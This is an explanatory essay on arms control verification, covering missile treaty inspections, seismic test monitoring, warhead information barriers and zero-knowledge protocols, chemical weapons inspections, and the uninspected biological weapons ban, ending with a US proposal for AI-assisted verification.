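The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, settles many possible disputes between inspectors and hosts in advance. If the owner stored a missile in pieces, the longest stage counted as a whole missile. A launch canister for a banned missile was assumed to contain one unless the owner proved otherwise. Once a government had tested one missile of a type as a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon, so inspectors did not have to judge what a particular missile was for.

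Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with the coordinates and a diagram of each base, and updated the list every six months. It also gave 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and reported each transfer between sites within 48 hours of completing it.

Inspectors needed to know the exact size of what they were looking for. In the summer of 1988 an American team visited six Soviet sites, picked one missile of each type at random, and measured and weighed it. A Soviet team did the same with American missiles. Every later inspector used these figures. Under a simple form of managed access, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container on the site that was big enough to hold the smallest banned item, but the host could keep smaller ones closed. Inspectors could examine a missile only from the outside.

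By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. The Soviet Union had declared 1,846 missiles for destruction and the United States 846.

### Nine hours to reach the site

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes the first 60 days of inspections as the busiest. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams made 31. Together they recorded 7,681 items and compared them with the lists.

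Each side could then make 185 short-notice visits to the other's bases over 13 years. It was allowed 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five.

An American team named the base it wanted to see only after landing in the Soviet Union. The Soviets then had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving the base and nine hours to get the team there. When the team arrived, Soviet escorts said how many missiles and launchers were present and marked them on a diagram. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to check, and some could watch the exits while others searched. The inspectors could not take photographs themselves, but if they could not identify an object, the host photographed it with their instant camera and each side got a print. Both team leaders signed the report.

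These rules made it hard to clear out a declared base before inspectors arrived, but inspectors had no right to visit a site that had never been listed. The agency's first director, General Roland Lajoie, said the inspection system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had missiles of one banned type, the SS-23, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty and left off its declaration. Inspectors could not have found them by visiting listed bases, though the missiles were few and did not change the military balance. Baker concludes that the strongest systems for checking American and Soviet missiles had no known major failures.

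Satellites covered some of that gap. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other "national technical means" of monitoring, or from hiding missiles from them. Up to six times a year, each side could also ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and bring the missiles outside. The host had to comply within six hours and keep everything in view until 12 hours after the request.

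*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The treaties included ten clauses against interfering with satellites and other remote monitoring, and seven against concealment, all of them in treaties between two countries. Few states had spy satellites during the Cold War, so most governments in a larger treaty would have gained little from such a clause.

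### Thirteen years at the factory gate

A factory in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk was harder to check. It had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. The two missiles had first stages that looked alike, and they left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. One useful difference was that the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25.

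The negotiators therefore let up to 30 Americans live outside the gate and monitor it day and night. The inspectors could not enter the factory, but they measured every vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and could X-ray a missile's canister to find the length of the stages inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have its end opened. The Soviets could not know in advance which canister the Americans would pick, so hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would have been risky.

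The United States made no comparable missile, but the treaty gave the Soviet Union an equal right to monitor an American factory. The Soviets chose a plant in Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Their inspectors watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that left the plant each week and measured any cargo large enough to be a Pershing stage.

The expectation of equal treatment shaped life at both sites. When Soviet officials at Votkinsk dealt with American requests, they often brought up how Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Utah. Phyllis Sanders, the American nurse at Votkinsk, wrote that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask permission a day ahead if they wanted to leave, and an escort always went with them.

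The worst dispute came in March 1990. The Americans had just installed their X-ray machine, and Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to how it stored images on tape. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a missile that came out on a railcar. The railcar sat in a shed under American observation until 9 March, when Soviet officials removed it and sent out two more missiles without scans. The Americans measured all three railcars by hand and looked inside the first canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who agreed after five days on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. The machine was in use by the end of the month.

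Members of the Open Skies treaty never found a comparable solution to their dispute over Kaliningrad. The dispute at Votkinsk was about a machine that engineers could adjust, and both governments wanted the INF Treaty to succeed because they were negotiating a larger one, START I.

The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, after what The Moscow Times (2012) describes as a 13-year American mission. START I also provided for monitoring at Votkinsk because it limited the SS-25, so American inspectors stayed until that treaty expired in December 2009.

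### START I and New START

START I and its successor, New START, covered the missiles and bombers that could reach one country from the other. Both governments wanted to keep many of these weapons, so inspectors had to check how many each side had rather than confirm that it had none.

| Treaty | In force | What it limited | Monitoring at missile factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | Banned all ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | Resident inspectors until 2001 |
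| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, and their warheads | Resident inspectors |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads each; 800 launchers and bombers | Notice when a missile leaves |

New START gave each country 45 days to report its missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, and each country then updated the figures every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each missile and heavy bomber also had a *unique identifier*, a number that inspectors could compare with the treaty's database, according to a U.S. Department of State summary. START I had used such numbers for mobile missiles.

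Suppose the database lists missiles 101 to 110 at a base. Inspectors find ten missiles there, but missile 110 is missing and in its place is missile 115, which is listed at a repair plant. The total is correct but the declaration is false, and the other side can ask where missile 110 has gone. Without the numbers, a host could fill gaps with missiles from a hidden stock, much as a plant operator might borrow nuclear material until the IAEA's inspectors leave.

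New START did not limit spare missiles, but it required each side to keep them at named sites away from the launchers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this rule and the identifiers reduced concern about hidden stocks. The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches a year, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

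Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only spare or retired ones. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted the warheads on it. The host could shroud each warhead, so inspectors saw how many there were but not their shape. If the host said an object was not a nuclear weapon, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons. Bombers are not normally loaded with nuclear weapons, so negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

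New START had no resident inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the George W. Bush administration had agreed to end monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, and that Russia refused a later American request to restore it. Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. Satellite images could not show what was inside the canister, but inspectors could use the missile's identifier to look for the same missile later at a base.

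In 2011 each country used all 18 of its inspections, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By the time of that update they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications.

### How the missile treaties ended

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

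American intelligence officials explained in 2018 how they thought Russia had hidden the violation. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to the Americans, Russia first tested the 9M729 at a banned range from a fixed launcher, then at a permitted range from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range.

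The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspection rights had ended in 2001, before the alleged tests. American inspectors still visited Russian bases under START I and New START, but those treaties covered only longer-range weapons, so Washington had to make its case from intelligence that it would not fully publish. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a 9M729 canister, but the display could not establish how far the missile flew. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August. Washington had another reason to leave, because China had not signed the treaty and had many missiles of the range it banned.

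New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. By then the two sides had carried out 328. Russia formally barred American inspectors in August 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he said it would keep to the treaty's limits. He pointed to Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, which he said had Western help, and asked how the West could expect to inspect such places. The war had made the trade-off between transparency and security worse for Russia. American inspectors had visited those bases for years, but what they saw became more dangerous to Russia once it believed their government was helping to attack the bases.

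Washington withheld its own data in return. The United States could still count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside each missile. In early 2024 the State Department reported that it could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit of 1,550 warheads.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Perry World House also blames the war in Ukraine and American doubts that the US arsenal was large enough, given China's build-up. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

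China has little reason to join. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

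### Scientists prepare a test ban

Washington and Moscow failed to agree in 1963 on whether a complete test ban should allow three inspections or seven. Seismologists then had decades to improve their methods before governments returned to the idea. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs. The group designed and tested a worldwide network for sharing seismic records, but did not negotiate a treaty. In the first large trial, in 1984, stations in 37 countries sent measurements of the tremors they recorded. Later trials in the 1990s used faster links and fuller data.

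Governments built many of the group's ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. Daley takes this as evidence that shared technical tests can come before political agreement, but warns that the work lasted two decades and took place within existing arms control institutions. The treaty has not entered into force, although most of its network is working.

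In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Within weeks, American seismologists were setting up instruments in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests, so their three stations recorded earthquakes, background noise and, later, chemical explosions. When nuclear testing resumed in 1987, Soviet officials made the scientists switch off the instruments during each test.

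The stations therefore measured how the ground carried tremors, not a Soviet bomb. The old, hard rock of Kazakhstan carries tremors better than Nevada's, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. This supported seismologists who argued that Washington had overestimated the size of Soviet tests when it accused Moscow of exceeding 150 kilotons. The project also showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments near a secret site, two years before officials tried the same thing.

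That official trial was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which both sides used seismometers as well as the American cable method. Scientists could use a cable measurement taken next to the bomb to correct the formula for estimating yield from distant tremors. But the cable could also pick up a burst of electrical signals that might reveal details of the bomb's design to an expert, so the host could add a device that blocked those signals and let the shock-wave measurement through.

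In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that used both methods. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could bring its cables. For those planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site and take rock samples. The two test limits from the 1970s took effect that December, after about 15 years of dispute over how to check them. The new rules were little used, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

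### Checking a warhead behind a screen

The missile treaties did not cover warheads in storage. A missile is hard to hide and its outside reveals fairly little, whereas a warhead is small and nearly everything about it is secret. An inspector who sees a sealed drum labelled as a warhead might suspect that it contains scrap. Measuring the drum's radiation could settle the question, but the full measurement could also show how much plutonium the weapon uses and how it is arranged.

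In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to solve this problem. The two countries had large stocks of plutonium from dismantled weapons, some of it still in the shape of weapon parts. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that it never went back into bombs. But the IAEA's staff come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help others build a bomb, so the two countries could not let the inspectors see details of the weapons' design.

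The scientists designed an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies show the proportions of the different forms of plutonium. Another counts neutrons, and a computer combines the two results to estimate the plutonium's mass. The device then checks whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It shows the inspector a green or red light for each check and erases the rest of the data. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors on a real part from an American weapon.

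One weakness of this approach is that an object with enough plutonium of the right kind would pass even if it were not a weapon part, because the device confirms only a few general properties. That mattered little for the Trilateral Initiative, which was concerned with the material, but it would matter for a treaty that counted warheads.

The other weakness is the device itself. The inspector may suspect that a device built by the host has a hidden switch that turns the light green, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspector has a hidden memory that records the secret data. The host also won't let the inspector examine the device after it has measured a real weapon, since traces of the measurement might remain. The two sides can build several copies together and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. They can also use electronics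 simple enough to examine. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype around a processor from 1975 for this reason, and because its makers could hardly have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection.

### A measurement that contains no secret

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Researchers now also study this approach for verifying claims about AI.

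The method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors might take the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on. A machine sends neutrons through each object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form a shadow picture that would reveal the warhead's design.

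To hide the picture, the host chooses a total, *N*, and preloads each detector before the inspection with *N* minus the count it expects from a genuine warhead. Suppose *N* is 5,000. The host preloads 4,000 counts behind a dense part, where it expects 1,000 neutrons, and 1,000 counts behind a thin part, where it expects 4,000. If the warhead is genuine, every detector finishes at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a flat pattern that looks the same for any design.

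Neutrons arrive at random, so the totals vary by about the square root of *N*, which is 71. Suppose the host has replaced a dense part with a lighter material, and 1,300 neutrons get through to one detector instead of 1,000. Its total will be near 5,300 instead of 5,000. That excess of 300 is more than four times the normal variation, and chance alone would produce one that large in a given detector less than once in 50,000 measurements.

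The preloaded counts must also vary at random. If the host loaded exactly 4,000 counts into the first detector, its total would vary only by the noise in the 1,000 measured neutrons, or about 32. The second detector's total would vary by about 63. An inspector who saw enough repeated totals could use these differences to work out the secret counts. The host therefore preloads counts that vary at random in the same way as measured neutrons, so every total varies by about 71.

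A host could still try to cheat by preloading 3,700 counts instead of 4,000, so that the fake warhead also finishes at 5,000. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of detectors for each object and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. If the rigged set is used on the reference warhead, the count finishes 300 short, revealing the cheating. With one reference and one fake, the host escapes detection half the time. Its chance of escaping detection in five straight rounds is one in 32, or about 3%.

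The detectors can be tubes of gel in which a neutron leaves a visible bubble. They contain no electronics in which a switch or memory could be hidden, so they are much easier to trust.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the method in computer simulations of an object made of ordinary materials. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then demonstrated it in a laboratory with patterns of steel and aluminium cubes (*A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2016). Real warheads would be harder to compare. The host would have to place each one in exactly the same position, because a small error would spoil the flat pattern and might reveal part of the design. Both sides would also need to agree on the reference warhead, since a false reference would make matching fakes look genuine.

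### Why no treaty has used it

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with working prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither country placed any material under it. Both countries' new leaders were less interested in the project, and officials had not settled how much material to submit or for how long.

The missile treaties never needed the technology. Under New START, a covered object on the front of a missile counted as a warhead unless the host showed that it wasn't nuclear, so a host had no reason to pass off a fake as real. A host would have a reason only if a treaty required countries to destroy warheads or to count those in storage. In 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their next treaty should include checks on the destruction of warheads, but their governments never completed it.

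Security agencies have also had little reason to accept the risk. Before a device could examine a real weapon in front of a rival's inspectors, each country's own specialists would have to certify that it could not leak secrets, and no government has had to ask them for this to meet a treaty deadline.

Even a perfect test could confirm only that 100 drums contain 100 real warheads. It could not rule out another 20 in an undeclared warehouse.

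## Why do chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons none?

The Americans at Votkinsk watched a missile factory, but chemical and biological weapons can come from plants that also make pesticides or vaccines. Anyone checking a ban on them therefore has to visit civilian companies. Inspectors have made thousands of such visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost as many members (189, compared with 193) but no inspectors.

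Both treaties use the same basic rule, the general purpose criterion. Under the biological treaty, a state may hold relevant materials only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a conference report by the analyst Richard Guthrie.

Chemical inspectors can measure quantities. An army would need tonnes of a chemical weapon, and a plant that makes tonnes of anything has purchase records, waste and stock to check. A government could keep a tiny sample of a living organism for lawful research and grow more later, so the IAEA's method of checking nuclear material against records would reveal little about a biological weapons programme. Biotechnology is also, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, hard to distinguish and highly integrated, meaning that its military and civilian uses look alike and that it is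 widespread in both sectors.

### How chemical inspections work

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The negotiators sorted the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger as weapons and their value to industry. They added a fourth category for plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because an owner might be able to adapt the equipment to make weapons.

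| Category | What it covers | Which sites inspectors visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and close relatives with almost no other use | All declared sites; a country may hold one tonne at most, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited commercial uses, including ingredients for weapons | Sites above a yearly limit of between 10 kg and 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
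| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Products that are not on any list | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year |

Companies report their activities to their own government, which sends the figures to the OPCW every year. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 industry visits a year, choosing from nearly 5,000 sites. They visited the riskier plants more often. An ordinary chemical plant might go many years without an inspection, but its owner could not predict when one would happen.

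At a plant, inspectors check the records and equipment against the declaration and look for signs that someone has made a Schedule 1 chemical. If they take a sample, they can set their instrument to compare it with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and report only the matches, which keeps the company's other products secret. This method is much like the information barrier that scientists designed for nuclear warheads, except that the OPCW has used its method in real inspections.

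The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and must soon begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. The host must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the landing, and the inspectors then have 84 hours to work.

Managed access applies throughout, so the host may, for example, limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there breaks the treaty. The delay of up to four and a half days gives a cheating state time to remove documents or small items, though clearing every trace from a production plant would be much harder.

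### Why industry and governments accepted them

In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty with very intrusive inspections. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections that a country could not refuse. American and British officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own secret sites, as American officials did in the missile talks that same year.

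Governments settled many of these worries by experiment. From 1988, more than a dozen countries had their own officials carry out trial inspections of domestic chemical plants under the draft rules. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its military sites. The trials indicated that inspectors could usually tell whether a site complied with the treaty without seeing everything there, and negotiators wrote the techniques that worked into the rules on managed access.

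Chemical companies opened plants for the trials and advised the negotiators. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, their representatives joined officials from more than 60 countries in supporting a ban. The companies also had commercial reasons to support it. In the 1980s, Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with supplies from Western firms, which embarrassed the industry and led governments to tighten export controls. A treaty offered more predictable trade.

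The convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so American companies stood to lose exports if the US Senate voted against ratification in 1997. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

Congress still limited what inspectors could do. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The convention contains no such exceptions. If other members adopted them, a government with something to hide could use them to obstruct inspectors.

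### Destroyed stockpiles and an unused right

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States held most of them. OPCW inspectors monitored their destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

Those figures cover only what governments declared. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not investigate who had made it, and Britain did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

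No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser has to name a place, which may reveal an intelligence source, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing there. It may also face a retaliatory request. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who propose an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, add that governments do not use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect.

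The right may still deter cheating, because a government planning a secret plant cannot be sure that no other government will request an inspection. Nobody can measure that effect, and it probably weakens with time, since a first request after nearly 30 years would look more hostile than one made when the treaty was new.

Syria gave the OPCW its hardest test. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and most were destroyed at sea or in other countries.

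The declaration was incomplete. An OPCW team spent more than a decade questioning Syria about gaps in it, and had resolved only seven of 26 issues when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Chemical attacks also continued, and by early 2023 OPCW investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for five of them.

Russia protected Syria at the United Nations, and in 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a separate investigation that was naming those responsible. The OPCW's members could go further because they can decide by vote, though neither of the steps they took ended Syria's programme. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation power to identify attackers. In 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, a penalty that Wasil and colleagues list as the convention's response to Syria's non-compliance.

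Syria's new government promised to cooperate, and inspectors began visiting sites that Assad's government had never declared. In 2025 the OPCW thought there might be more than 100 of these sites. Its inspectors had verified the removal of a large arsenal, but they could not find everything Syria had concealed while Assad was in power.

### A biological ban with forms to fill in

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969, when most governments were still discussing them together with chemical ones. President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal that November. His advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for it, so a ban without inspections seemed to carry little risk. In 1971 the Soviet Union agreed to discuss the two kinds of weapons separately.

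Members who suspect a violation can consult one another or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories, which both denied. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

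In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they widened the exchange. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), their annual forms now cover laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, published research, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The unit, which collects and distributes the forms, has four staff.

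Participation has risen. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57%) had filed that year's return. In a briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the support unit's chief said that 63 members had filed every year since 2020 and 35 had never filed. About 65% of the 2025 returns were open only to other member governments.

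Few of those governments read the forms. The unit polled about 60 officials at a workshop in late 2024, and 59% said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' forms, while only 7% did so regularly. More than three-quarters thought members would benefit from discussing the forms together, which they do not do now.

Other governments can use a completed form to decide which laboratories to ask about, and they can compare it with scientific papers or the previous year's answers. The form itself cannot reveal laboratories that a government leaves out, or what scientists in the listed ones intend to do with their results. The unit's chief told members that the forms are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". Governments report their own activities in them, but members never agreed to use the reports to judge compliance.

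### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The full programme, including the military's own institutes, employed tens of thousands of people. Many of the buildings looked like ordinary medical research centres, and some were used for real medical work, so analysts could not tell from satellite photographs what they were for.

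In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological site. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but the treaty did not require the Soviet Union to allow an investigation. Soviet doctors presented the infected-meat explanation to American audiences in 1988, and some respected scientists found it plausible.

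The Soviet government also filed the new annual forms from 1987 while the programme continued. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and his account led the British and American governments to confront Mikhail Gorbachev.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. American and Russian researchers then mapped the victims' locations and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. In its annual return that year, Russia admitted that offensive work had continued until March 1992. The form on past programmes therefore recorded the violation only after Moscow had decided to admit it.

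### Visits that broke down

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to resolve their suspicions by visiting one another's sites. In January 1991 a British and American team toured four Biopreparat institutes, knowing from Pasechnik what to look for. The hosts offered a peaceful explanation for each piece of equipment, but the scale and layout of the institutes persuaded the visitors that he had told the truth.

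A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, wrote that he saw no sign of an American weapons programme but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report alleging one. If he was right, the team gathered accurate evidence that those officials had no intention of using.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site, with military sites to follow. British and American teams returned to Russia in 1993 and 1994. The Russians asked to see plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, including one in Indiana that the US Army had built for biological weapons during the Second World War. Pfizer had trade secrets to protect, and the visits made American drug companies wary of a treaty that would bring more inspectors.

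The governments never agreed on rules for the military sites, and the visits stopped after 1994. Each side wanted access equal to what it gave, but their facilities were not comparable. Britain and the United States wanted to see institutes that had recently worked on weapons. The Americans had closed their own programme more than 20 years earlier, so Russia asked to visit companies, defence laboratories and former weapons plants. Foreign inspectors have still not examined Russia's main military biological institutes. The United States continues to accuse Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

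### The protocol that Washington rejected

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had meanwhile begun to consider inspections that would apply to all of them. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts, known as VEREX, studied 21 possible measures. Some, such as satellite images and surveys of scientific publications, could be used from a distance. Others, such as interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring, required access to sites. VEREX concluded that no measure could establish compliance alone, but that combinations could strengthen the treaty.

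Formal talks started in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have occasionally visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated accusations of cheating.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not save it. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, would endanger biodefence work and company secrets, and could weaken export controls. Most US allies wanted to continue. The negotiating group worked by consensus, however, and CBW Events (2025) points out that without that rule its work could have continued, as several delegates wanted.

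The objection about biodefence had some merit. That September, *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects to study biological threats. Washington had left the projects out of its annual forms, and officials said the work was defensive and therefore lawful. Inspectors might have learned about American weaknesses from it, but other governments could fairly ask how to tell such work from a weapons programme.

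### Would inspections help?

Opponents argue that inspectors would visit legitimate laboratories and miss weapons projects. Such a project could be small, and its staff could give a medical reason for almost everything in the building. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason.

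False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose that one of 1,000 declared sites belongs to a weapons programme, and that inspectors have an 80% chance of recognising it but also wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent sites. They would suspect about 50 innocent laboratories and probably the guilty one, so fewer than one suspicion in 50 would be correct. Each false suspicion would take up a company's or government's time and expose its secrets, and a real violator could point to these mistakes to dismiss the case against it.

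Supporters of inspection reply that it can be useful without catching every small project. The Soviet programme was enormous and used civilian institutes as cover. Regular visits would have forced the Soviet government either to move the work to secret sites, at great expense, or to keep deceiving trained visitors who could return. In the example above, inspectors would follow up their 50 suspicions with records, interviews and further visits rather than treat them as proof of violations.

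Iraq provides some evidence for this view. It denied ever producing biological weapons, but United Nations inspectors found that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological weapons, and it disclosed much more after a senior official defected in August. The Security Council had imposed the inspectors' powers on a defeated country, and no member would accept such powers in a general treaty. Even so, the case shows that inspectors can use records to expose a large biological programme without finding a weapon.

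The two sides also disagree about how weak inspections would affect the ban. Opponents fear that a clean report would create false confidence and protect a cheat from suspicion. Supporters expect regular visits to make openness normal, so that a refusal would stand out. The treaty's record without inspectors does not clearly support either view. The treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives it much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. Other causes, including doubts about the weapons' military value, make the treaty's contribution hard to measure.

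Inspections would probably be more useful against a large state programme than a small one. The draft protocol might have made another Biopreparat harder to hide, but it could not have given much assurance that a few scientists in one laboratory were following the rules.

### President Trump's proposal and the current talks

The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a Working Group to strengthen the convention. Its seven topics include compliance and verification.

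On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. At a General Assembly committee that autumn, American officials invited other countries to join the effort, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

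The White House published no plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a long-standing treaty observer's account in The Trench, describes an American briefing in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain confidence in it.

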